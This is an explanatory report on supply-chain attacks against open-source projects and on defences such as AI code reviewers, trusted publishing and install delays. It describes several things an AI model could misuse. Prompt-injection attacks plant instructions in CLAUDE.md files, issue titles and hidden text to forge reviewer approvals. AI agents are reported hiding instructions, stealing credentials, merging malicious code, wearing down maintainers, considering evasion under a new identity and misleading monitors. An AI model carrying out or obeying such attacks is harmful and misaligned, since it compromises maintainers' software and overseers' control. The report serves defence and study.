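Datadog built an AI reviewer called BewAIre to look for malicious changes in the nearly 10,000 pull requests its repositories receive each week. According to *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, BewAIre receives the changed code along with details such as the author and the type of repository, then classes the change as benign or malicious and explains why. The model was less accurate on very large changes, so the system splits them into pieces and treats the whole change as malicious if it classes any piece as malicious. The alerts go to the company's security engineers.

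The first prototypes had a false alarm rate of more than 10%. Six months of work brought it below 0.03%. At Datadog's volume, the first rate would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week, and the second at most three. The team told the model about its recurring mistakes, excluded known safe patterns and kept adding new examples. For several months, the team also ran the system in the background while engineers checked every alert.

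Lamb and colleagues report an accuracy above 99.3% on a test set of several hundred pull requests. Most of these were harmless, so a reviewer that approved everything would also have scored well. They also report a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless changes. If the system was right about nearly all the harmless changes, it caught at least about 87% of the malicious ones. The figures come from Datadog, which offers the reviewer to its customers.

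On 27 February 2026, BewAIre flagged the first pull request that hackerbot-claw sent to Datadog. According to the times Hamsen and colleagues give, the alert came 33 seconds after the pull request opened and 16 seconds after the build system ran the attacker's command, which failed. BewAIre also flagged the second attempt, but the faulty workflow was still in place, and this time the command worked.

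In the attack on Datadog, the attacker's code did run, but limited permissions kept the damage small. *TeamPCP hitting supply chains, AI agents leveling up* (Maher, 2026), a Datadog newsletter, is therefore too generous in crediting the company's controls with keeping the attack "from landing". The alert was still useful because it prompted the security team to look for the flaw immediately. To prevent this kind of attack, the build system would have to wait for the reviewer's verdict before running anything.

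### Reviewers that refused planted instructions

At Ambient Code, hackerbot-claw attacked the AI reviewer, Claude Code, which reads a project's instructions from the file CLAUDE.md. According to Sharma, the attacker's pull request replaced that file with instructions to make an unauthorised commit and post a comment approving the change. In a second pull request, the attacker disguised similar instructions as ordinary review policy. Both times, the workflow loaded the attacker's version of the file as trusted instructions.

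The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised both attempts and began each review with a warning. In its reasoning on the second, it wrote, "I will not follow those instructions. I'll post an honest review instead." That review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

The workflow also prevented the model from changing files, so it could not have made the commit even if it had obeyed. The model could read pull requests and post comments, so it could still have posted the false approval as a comment. The rest of the set-up was risky because the workflow used GitHub's privileged trigger and any GitHub user could start it, which Anthropic's documentation warns against.

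Claude also refused the instructions that hackerbot-claw had planted in two issues at Datadog, where Claude assigned bug reports to teams. Four refusals are too few to show that a model is safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance is 58.4% in just 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent, these figures imply about one success in 400 attempts for Opus and one in 12 for Haiku. At that rate, even Haiku would refuse four attempts in a row about 70% of the time.

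An attack on the coding assistant Cline did succeed. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had shown that an attacker could plant an instruction in an issue's title to take control of the AI system that sorted Cline's issues, and then use that system to compromise the project's releases. Maher reports that an unknown attacker soon exploited the flaw to publish on npm a doctored version of Cline that installed the OpenClaw agent on about 4,000 developers' machines.

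### A search for hidden instructions on GitHub

In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware published *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, the first large count of such attempts. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but that an AI agent receives when it reads the raw version of a page. They collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all, and added about 48 million issues, pull requests and comments from an archive going back to August 2025. They separately checked the README files (introductory pages) of two million popular projects.

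They could not simply search for typical phrases. When they tried this on one month of data, 116 of the 123 matches they reviewed were false alarms, including ordinary English and people discussing prompt injection. They therefore started from all hidden text and narrowed it down:

| Step | Issues, pull requests and comments left |
|---|---|
| Collected | 142.7 million |
| Contained hidden text | 4.9 million |
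| Flagged by a fast AI model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger AI model | 13,141 |
| Contained more than text from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as addressed to AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

People reviewed 5,251 items by hand. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of them as attacks, but only 32 were. It had put another 11 real attacks in a different category. Most of the 2,281 confirmed texts were harmless, and two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents.

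The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. The README files contained four more, for a total of 47. Twenty-four of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Seventeen of these agents sorted issues, five worked in build systems, and only two reviewed code. The other 19 addressed any agent that read them. The most common aim was to steal the agent's secrets, but eight attacks were meant to forge its verdict, for example by claiming that an issue had already passed review.

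The average rate is a poor guide to the risk for a well-known project, because 19 of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to six organisations: Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. Nine attacks included the names of the agent's own tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably studied the project's workflow. A rule against new accounts would have stopped few of the attacks. Of the 35 from accounts that still existed, only two came from accounts less than a month old. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works.

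The true number of attempts must be higher. Nakibly and Babo did not count visible instructions, and they did not search commit messages, code or instruction files, so their method could not have found the altered CLAUDE.md at Ambient Code. The AI models may have wrongly discarded other attacks before anyone saw them. The archive is also very incomplete. In August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues the researchers collected directly.

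The researchers' list of attacks seems to omit at least one known case, the bug report on myPhotos in which Mythos 5 hid instructions for coding agents in late July. Their collection should have covered that period completely, but none of the listed attacks dates from 25 to 28 July. Somebody may have removed the report before the researchers collected it, or the models may have missed it.

The researchers tested each of the 43 attacks on five models with simulated tools. Four models never followed the planted instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed them eight times, mostly when it was sorting issues. Neither of the two attacks on code reviewers worked. When the researchers removed the hidden text, no model carried out the planted instructions. They ran each attack only once on each model, so these results are a rough guide.

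Models that resisted attacks sometimes gave no answer. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't answer 22 of the 43 items, and Sonnet 5.5 didn't answer 16. An attacker who can't get an AI reviewer to approve a change may therefore still be able to stop it from returning a review. A project should treat a missing review as unfinished work, not as approval.

### How much bad code AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer that ignores planted instructions can still overlook a security flaw. Chen and colleagues built MalPR-Bench, a set of 89 harmful and 50 harmless pull requests, to measure this. They based most of the harmful ones on real security flaws from projects' histories and public warnings, so the benchmark tests whether a reviewer notices a dangerous flaw, not whether it recognises an attacker.

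The researchers tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 of the harmful changes and compared it with their own reviewer, PRGuard, running on a DeepSeek model. They recorded whether each reviewer blocked the change and whether it named the flaw that made it dangerous.

| Result | CodeRabbit | PRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of all 31 | 24 | 22 |
| Named the real flaw, of all 31 | 16 | 22 |
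| Named the real flaw, of 12 that PRGuard had discovered | 4 | 10 |
| Named the real flaw, of the other 19 | 12 | 12 |

PRGuard's lead comes entirely from the 12 flaws that an earlier run of PRGuard had found using a different model. On the other 19, the two reviewers did equally well, so the comparison is weak evidence that PRGuard is better.

The gap between CodeRabbit's first two figures matters more to a maintainer. At least eight times, CodeRabbit blocked a harmful change without naming the real flaw. The change's author could then fix the problem CodeRabbit had raised, and a maintainer who saw it fixed might merge the change with the real flaw still in it. CodeRabbit had the most trouble with missing security checks. It blocked nine of the 14 changes that lacked a check but named the missing check in only three. A human reviewer can compensate by asking which checks should be there.

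When Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard twice on 44 harmful changes, up to a quarter of its verdicts changed, so a project shouldn't let a pass on the second run override a block on the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested AI tools on ordinary code review, without attackers. They took 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 pull requests and wrote a test for each problem. They then gave each tool's comments to a coding agent and checked whether the agent's corrected code passed. The code passed 20% to 32% of the tests with comments from a single tool (Claude Code, Codex, Devin or PR-Agent), and 41.5% for the four tools combined. This measure is strict. In one case the AI found the right problem but suggested a weaker fix, which counted as a failure.

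Two of the researchers examined 92 of the tools' other comments and judged 84% useful. AI and human reviewers seem to notice different things, so an AI reviewer is more valuable as an addition to a human than as a replacement. That study dates from March 2026, and newer models may find more. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 planted bugs, and that a reviewer from a second vendor caught about two thirds of those a Claude reviewer missed. It did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

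### Limits on a reviewer's powers

An AI reviewer needs to read code and post comments, but it doesn't need the keys for publishing a release. A successful prompt injection could expose any secret the reviewer can access. Hamsen and colleagues advise projects to run the model in a step without sensitive secrets and to allow it only the few tools it needs. Telling the model to leave secrets alone is not enough. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, point out that agents sometimes disobey such instructions, even soon after apologising for doing so. They recommend keeping secrets entirely outside the environment where an agent can act.

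A workflow should load an AI reviewer's instructions from the project's own branch, never from the pull request, which is where Ambient Code's workflow got them. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing text hidden by outsiders before an agent sees it, but keeping notes left by the project's own members and bots. They found 47 such notes in 10 projects, each recording an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can write a similar note, so software that acts on one should first check who wrote it.

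Only a person should have the right to merge code. An AI reviewer's objection usually points to something a maintainer can check in the code, but its approval may mean only that it missed the problem or followed the attacker's instructions. In the myNetwork case, Sinan Can Demir sensibly used Claude as a second opinion alongside his own test of the code. A second AI reviewer can catch more honest mistakes, but it protects less well against manipulation because both reviewers read the attacker's planted text. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that if an attacker can trick one agent, two may be no safer, and they want a human to stay in the review.

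That human also has to deal with the false alarms. PRGuard wrongly blocked four or five of the 50 harmless changes in MalPR-Bench, depending on the model it used. Suppose a project receives 50 harmless pull requests a week, or 2,600 a year. An 8% error rate would wrongly block 208 of them, which at 15 minutes each would take a maintainer 52 hours. Datadog's rate of 0.03% would block fewer than one a year. The harmless changes in MalPR-Bench were all security fixes, which may look more suspicious than ordinary changes, so the real number could be well below 208.

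Poor comments from AI reviewers take up developers' time even when they block nothing. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 open-source projects. Developers left 15,652 of them, or 29%, unresolved. In a sample of 470 discussions about unresolved comments, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developers had made the choice on purpose. Developers can also mark a comment as resolved without following it, so the share of suggestions adopted is a stricter measure. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people.

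Maintainers who see many false alarms will probably start to ignore warnings, including correct ones. Most volunteer projects lack the paid staff that Datadog had to reduce its false alarms. But a small project can copy one part of Datadog's method by running the reviewer for a few weeks without letting it block anything, and counting how many of its warnings were worth reading.

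## Which defences worked in these cases and what a project can do

The table shows how each of the main attacks came to light and what harm it did.

| Case | Point of entry | In charge | Who or what noticed | Time to detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Maintainer's role | A person or people | Andres Freund, looking into slow logins | 33 days after the first bad release | No known use of the backdoor |
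| myNetwork | Merge decision | AI agent | Sinan Can Demir, a bystander | During the agent's 34.5-hour run | None found |
| PyPI package | Package registry | AI agent | PyPI's automated security systems | About an hour | Ran on 15 systems; one company lost credentials |
| RubyGems | Package registry | AI agents | Mend's scanning tool | The first day | Sign-ups closed for four days; code ran on other people's servers |
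| Datadog's scanner | Build system | Probably an AI agent | Datadog's AI reviewer | 33 seconds | One harmless commit |
| Trivy | Build system | Unknown | Vandalism on the project's page gave it away | 16 to 36 hours after the first misuse of the token | Deleted releases; in March, a release that stole credentials |
| prt-scan | Build systems | Probably a person using AI-written code | Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher | Three weeks | Stolen keys; 106 malicious npm versions |
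| Axios | Maintainer's account | People | Outsiders, who reported the bad versions | About 40 minutes | Malware on an unknown number of machines |
| Fedora's installer | Merge decision | AI agent, operator unknown | Adam Williamson, reading one account's history | Seven weeks after its first suspicious change | A pointless change merged, then reversed |

The PyPI figure may be a little low. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, noze's summary of a later assessment by Anthropic, gives the length of that attack as 90 minutes.

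Automated systems detected attacks fastest, but usually too late to prevent them. At PyPI and Datadog the attacker's code had already run, and at RubyGems the flood went on for another day. People noticed most of the other attacks, and many of these people had no responsibility for the project. A project can't plan for the luck that led to some of these discoveries. Freund was looking into a slow computer, and Demir wanted something to put on his CV.

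Much of the protection came from settings that nobody had to watch. More than 90% of the prt-scan attempts failed, some because projects required approval before a newcomer's code could run. At Datadog, tight permissions limited a successful attack to one commit on a side branch. In contrast, a scanner had detected Trivy's faulty workflow three months before the first known attack on it, but the workflow stayed in place.

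The table can include only attacks that somebody found. Counting any undetected attacks would make the detection times longer and the defences look worse.

### A second maintainer's approval

A code host can block a change from being merged until a maintainer other than its author has approved it. The approval should lapse if the author then edits the code. The agent on myNetwork replaced its malicious code twice, and without this rule, an approval of an earlier version would have covered the new one.

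If two reviewers each have an even chance of spotting a hidden flaw, and they read independently, the chance that both miss it is one in four. In practice the chance is higher, because a disguise that fools one careful reader will often fool another. The extra reviewing time is easier to predict. A project that spends ten hours a week on review would need up to ten more. Many projects could require two reviewers only for the files that attackers favour, such as build scripts, dependency lists and test data that people can't read. A project with one maintainer can't require two reviewers unless it finds a second person.

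Requiring a second approval might well have changed the outcome in Fedora's installer, where the agent wore down one maintainer with a series of plausible answers. A colleague who had not taken part in that exchange would have seen only a patch that had little to do with the bug. It is doubtful that the rule would have helped at XZ, because Lasse Collin would have been the second reviewer, the backdoor looked like ordinary test data, and the script that activated it was never in the repository. The rule would not have protected axios, because the attackers published directly to npm without submitting anything to be merged.

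### Publishing accounts and trusted publishing

A stolen account lets an attacker skip review, so accounts that can publish need more protection than a password. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that npm, which GitHub owns, now blocks a high-impact account from publishing for 72 hours after someone changes its email address or uses a recovery code. The delay gives the real owner time to notice a theft.

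Some developers think a three-day freeze is too short for people who travel or take leave. One critic said he bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let him reset the author's password and send code to about 70,000 companies. A longer freeze would not help much in that case, because any warning npm sent to the old address would go to whoever bought the domain.

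Trusted publishing removes the stored password or token that thieves look for. As Zorz (2026) explains in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, the maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

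Trusted publishing takes some work to set up, and many projects have not done it. In May 2026 Commit, a company that scores packages for risk, checked 27 of npm's most-downloaded packages and found that about half had not switched (*Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*). Commit argues that trusted publishing is the best defence against the kind of theft that hit axios. That is probably right if the package accepts no other credential, but an attacker who controls the maintainer's computer, as the axios attackers did, might still be able to change the workflow or the settings.

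Trusted publishing also depends on how precisely the registry identifies the publisher. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm recorded only the repository's name, although GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, somebody else could claim the old name and publish the package. Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. It reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. According to Bloom, GitHub last replied on 8 July and left six further messages unanswered.

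GitHub announced on 2 October that a trusted-publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless somebody uses it, and that the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether this covers settings that were already in use. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw. Maintainers who have renamed or moved a repository should therefore check their settings and delete any they no longer need.

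A more serious failure occurred on 1 June, when attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a credential-stealing worm inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they used a compromised maintainer account to put a fake release workflow on temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. According to the report, npm accepted the releases because it checked the workflow's file name but not which branch it was on. Protection on the main branch didn't help because the attackers never touched that branch.

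With staged publishing, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) recommends that projects let their workflows submit versions to the queue but not release them. It also warns that each setting applies separately, so one forgotten setting that allows direct release can let a version skip the queue even if the others forbid it.

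Staged publishing would probably have stopped the attack on TanStack. The 84 malicious versions would have waited for approval from a maintainer, who would have had good reason to ask where they came from. *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* describes how the attack led the maintainer of nuqs, a JavaScript library with over three million downloads a week, to rebuild its release process. But the approval step does little if the maintainer approves releases out of habit, and it would not have stopped Jia Tan, who as the maintainer could have approved the malicious releases.

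### Signed provenance and reproducible builds

Provenance is a signed record of where a package came from. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that every package published through trusted publishing includes proof of its source and build environment. npm adds this record automatically, so the publisher has almost nothing to do, but users have to decide which repository and branch they expect and reject packages built from anywhere else.

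Few people seem to check provenance records. Red Hat's malicious packages had valid provenance, and the record correctly named the temporary branches, but nobody checked it. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. A valid record proves that a certain workflow built the package, not that the code is safe. Provenance is most useful as a warning when a record is missing. If a package has had records for two years and a new version has none, somebody may have published that version with a stolen password.

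Some developers want authors to sign their packages personally, as Linux distributions have long required. In a debate reported by InfoQ, one complained that npm had refused this for a decade. Another replied that distributions are safer because fewer people can publish and updates arrive with a delay. The same developer added that a compromised build system will sign malware too. The XZ case supports the reply, since Jia Tan was authorised to sign releases.

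A build is reproducible if anybody who starts from the same source code and tools gets the same file, down to the last bit. Outsiders can then build a release and compare it with the published one. Most of the work is in preparing the build, because details such as the time of the build or the order of files can change the result.

Reproducible builds could have exposed part of the XZ attack, because an archive made independently from the repository would have lacked the altered build script. The comparison would have to start from the repository, since Debian could have reproduced its own XZ package from the bad archive and got the same backdoor each time. Reproducible builds would not have helped on myNetwork, where the dropper would have been in the repository and therefore in every rebuild.

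### Waiting before installing a new version

Many malicious releases are available for only a few hours. The PyPI package was up for about an hour, the bad axios versions for less than three, and the malicious Trivy release for about three. Anybody who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided all of these.

Several tools now hold back new package versions. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, waits three days before proposing a new version, InfoQ reports. GitHub also sells companies a filter that can block brand-new npm versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*). The need for such delays is growing as AI agents install more software without asking anyone. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, not counting dependencies. The estimate is based on a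 few dozen organisations and comes from a company that sells security products.

In the InfoQ debate, one developer called waiting the "lowest tech solution" he had seen in a long while. Another answered that it gives scanners time to work and does not depend on their rules being up to date. For most packages, this is true even if everybody waits, because security companies still install new versions within minutes. But a person using an affected system found the XZ backdoor, and a universal delay would have postponed that discovery.

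Against a patient attacker, even a 30-day wait can be too short. In the XZ case, a 30-day wait after the first backdoored release would have ended on 25 March 2024, three days before Freund told Debian. Waiting also delays fixes for real vulnerabilities. A project can make exceptions for urgent fixes, but should judge urgency by a published security advisory, not by what the person asking for the update says.

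Waiting before installing new versions does not protect against changes to existing ones. In March, Trivy's attacker redirected the labels of existing versions, so users' tools detected no new version. Trent (2026) writes in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* that PyPI has closed one similar gap by refusing changes to older releases. Trent also writes that since 8 July, npm's installer has skipped the scripts that packages run during installation unless the user's project has approved them. The axios dropper ran from such a script, so the new default would have stopped it on most machines. The default does not stop malware that runs when somebody starts the program.

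### Scanning at the registry

The best time to catch a malicious package is before anyone can install it, and only the registry can do that for everyone. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced a system in which npm scans each new version before releasing it. Depending on the result, npm publishes the version, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. This usually takes about five minutes, and publishers may be able to appeal a block.

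If PyPI's systems had identified Mythos 5's package before publication instead of an hour after it, the package would not have run on any of the 15 machines. It is uncertain whether a scanner could have been that quick, because nobody has published how PyPI's systems identified the package.

OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes scanning before publication but questions how well the scanner will work. npm had already been scanning every version for months, and campaigns such as Shai-Hulud had still got through. GitHub has not published the share of malware the scanner catches or its false-alarm rate. The article predicts that the scanner will catch copies of known attacks but miss packages that start out clean and turn harmful in a later version.

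OpenSourceMalware also sees a contradiction in GitHub's statements. In April, GitHub said that a person confirms each detection, because a false alarm rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. OpenSourceMalware argues that no person could do this in five minutes. But GitHub gives five minutes as the usual delay, not as a limit on reviews of suspicious packages. The complaint about missing figures is stronger, and GitHub could settle it by publishing them.

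The disclosure rule puts part of the burden of defence on honest publishers, and attackers will ignore it. Anyone whose package does something that looks like malware, as a security testing tool might, must now declare this and explain why in a separate file. The declaration is permanent.

Scanning at a registry would not have helped with XZ, which reached its users through Linux distributions. It also does not protect the companies that do the scanning, which have to run hostile code to study it. The security company that Mythos 5 stole from had left real credentials within reach. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes how StepSecurity runs each package in a fresh environment that holds no credentials, records what the package does, and then destroys the environment.

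### What to do with a suspicious change under pressure

These defences leave one situation to human judgement: a stranger offers a useful change, something about it looks wrong, and people are demanding an answer. In an invented example, Oona maintains a small library that calculates tide times. At six on a Friday evening, an account named saltmarsh-dev sends her a pull request that fixes a real crash on leap days but also makes the installer download "test data" from an unfamiliar website. The sender wants a release that night because harbour offices depend on the library.

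1. Stop the clock. Oona replies once that she will look at the change by Wednesday, and then turns off notifications for the discussion. A stranger's deadline does not bind her. If somebody claims that the release fixes a dangerous vulnerability, she can ask for the details in private, and an honest reporter will have them. On the blog Adventures in Nodeland, a Node.js maintainer who was the target of a similar deception lists the signs he should have noticed. The conversation was a little too professional and urgent, the sender kept pushing for immediate action, and the software he was supposed to install came as a direct download link.

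2. Judge the code and not the persona. It makes no difference whether saltmarsh-dev is a person or an agent, polite or rude, new or well known. Oona goes through the changed files and asks whether the leap-day fix needs each one. The fix is four lines long and does not need the download. She can write those four lines herself, which gets the users their fix and takes away the reason for the hurry.

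3. Count endorsements only from people you already know. On Saturday a second account writes that it works for a harbour office, has tested the change and found it safe. Oona has never heard of this person, so the comment counts for nothing. If the praise came from an old acquaintance, she would ask them about it through a channel they had used before, since somebody may have stolen the account.

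4. Run the code only in isolation, without credentials. Oona may not need to run it at all, because a download that she can't explain is reason enough to refuse. If she does, she should use a virtual machine that contains no passwords, keys or personal files, and delete it afterwards. The same goes for an AI assistant that she asks for help, which may find instructions planted in the code. Vyskočil and colleagues treat the model, the text it reads and the code it writes as equally untrusted.

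5. Ask for a second reader. Oona sends the changed files to a friend who maintains another project, without the comments, and asks, "What does this do when somebody installs it?" If she asked whether the change was all right, or forwarded the whole argument, her friend would be under the same pressure as she is. If she can't find a reader, the change can wait.

6. Close and report. Oona closes the pull request with one sentence, "This adds a download that the fix does not need", and locks the discussion so that nobody can draw her into an argument. She reports both accounts to the code host and looks at what else they have done. When Demir did this during the myNetwork attack, he found the instructions that the agent had hidden in another project by the same developer, SC Media reports. Closing the request may not be the end of it. UK AISI found that after the public challenge its agent had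 considered continuing under a fresh identity.

If the code has already run somewhere with access to credentials, Oona has to replace all of those credentials. Cullen gives npm developers this advice in an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities.

Oona never had to prove that saltmarsh-dev was an attacker. If the sender was honest but careless, they have lost a few days and can resubmit the fix without the download. Oona has spent perhaps an hour. The procedure would not have protected Jason Saayman of axios, because his attackers reached him through a business meeting rather than a pull request. The first step might still have made him pause before he installed what the meeting seemed to require.

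### What code hosts, AI developers and evaluators have undertaken

GitHub can protect millions of projects by changing one default, even if their maintainers never hear about it. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes the changes GitHub made between March and July 2026. By default, its build service no longer fetches strangers' code in the most commonly abused kinds of workflow. Strangers' builds can also no longer alter the cache, a method used in the TanStack attack. InfoQ notes that the automatic changes are the moderate ones, and that projects still have to opt in to the strongest protections, staged and trusted publishing. Code hosts also have to respond to people who report flaws, and according to Bloom, GitHub stopped responding for almost three months.

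In July, Anthropic blamed its own incidents mainly on the test set-up. It now describes them as "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", in a statement quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The two issues are motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company paused its cyber evaluations and resumed them with more controls. A new system detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

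A model's explanations can mislead a monitor. According to noze, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and still only about 50% when it could not.

Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. It has since added a hacking task that a model cannot solve within the rules, to see whether the model stops. The task is a sensible addition because it closely resembles the situation in the UK test, but models may learn to recognise it.

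UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents left behind and to notify the people they had contacted. OpenAI, by contrast, had not told RubyGems about its agents when outside researchers published their findings four months later. Registry staff can't repair damage properly if they don't know what caused it, so developers and evaluators should tell them as soon as they find out, even if the inquiry is unfinished.

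UK AISI also advises organisations to make security a board responsibility, to join the free Early Warning service of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and to require Cyber Essentials, a British security certificate, throughout their supply chains. This advice is reasonable for a company, but it does not suit a volunteer like Lasse Collin, who had no board and no contract with the companies that relied on XZ. Requiring a certificate from him would only add to his unpaid work.

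### Who pays for the maintainer's time

Nearly every defence that depends on judgement takes somebody's time. In a hypothetical project, a second reader paid $60 an hour for ten hours a week would cost $31,200 a year. A large company that uses the software could easily afford that, but most volunteers could not.

In these cases, little money went to reviewers. Collin and Demir were unpaid, and curl's bounty went to the people who sent in reports, not to the maintainers who had to read them. Datadog's staff were paid, so they could spend six months reducing their AI reviewer's false alarms.

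Companies that depend on a project can pay its maintainer directly or lend the project an employee for a few hours a week as a second reviewer. Lending an employee helps small projects more, because a lone maintainer needs another person's judgement as well as money. It also carries a risk, since XZ's maintainer accepted help from someone who turned out to be an attacker. A company should introduce its employee through someone the maintainer already knows, and the maintainer should still review the employee's code.
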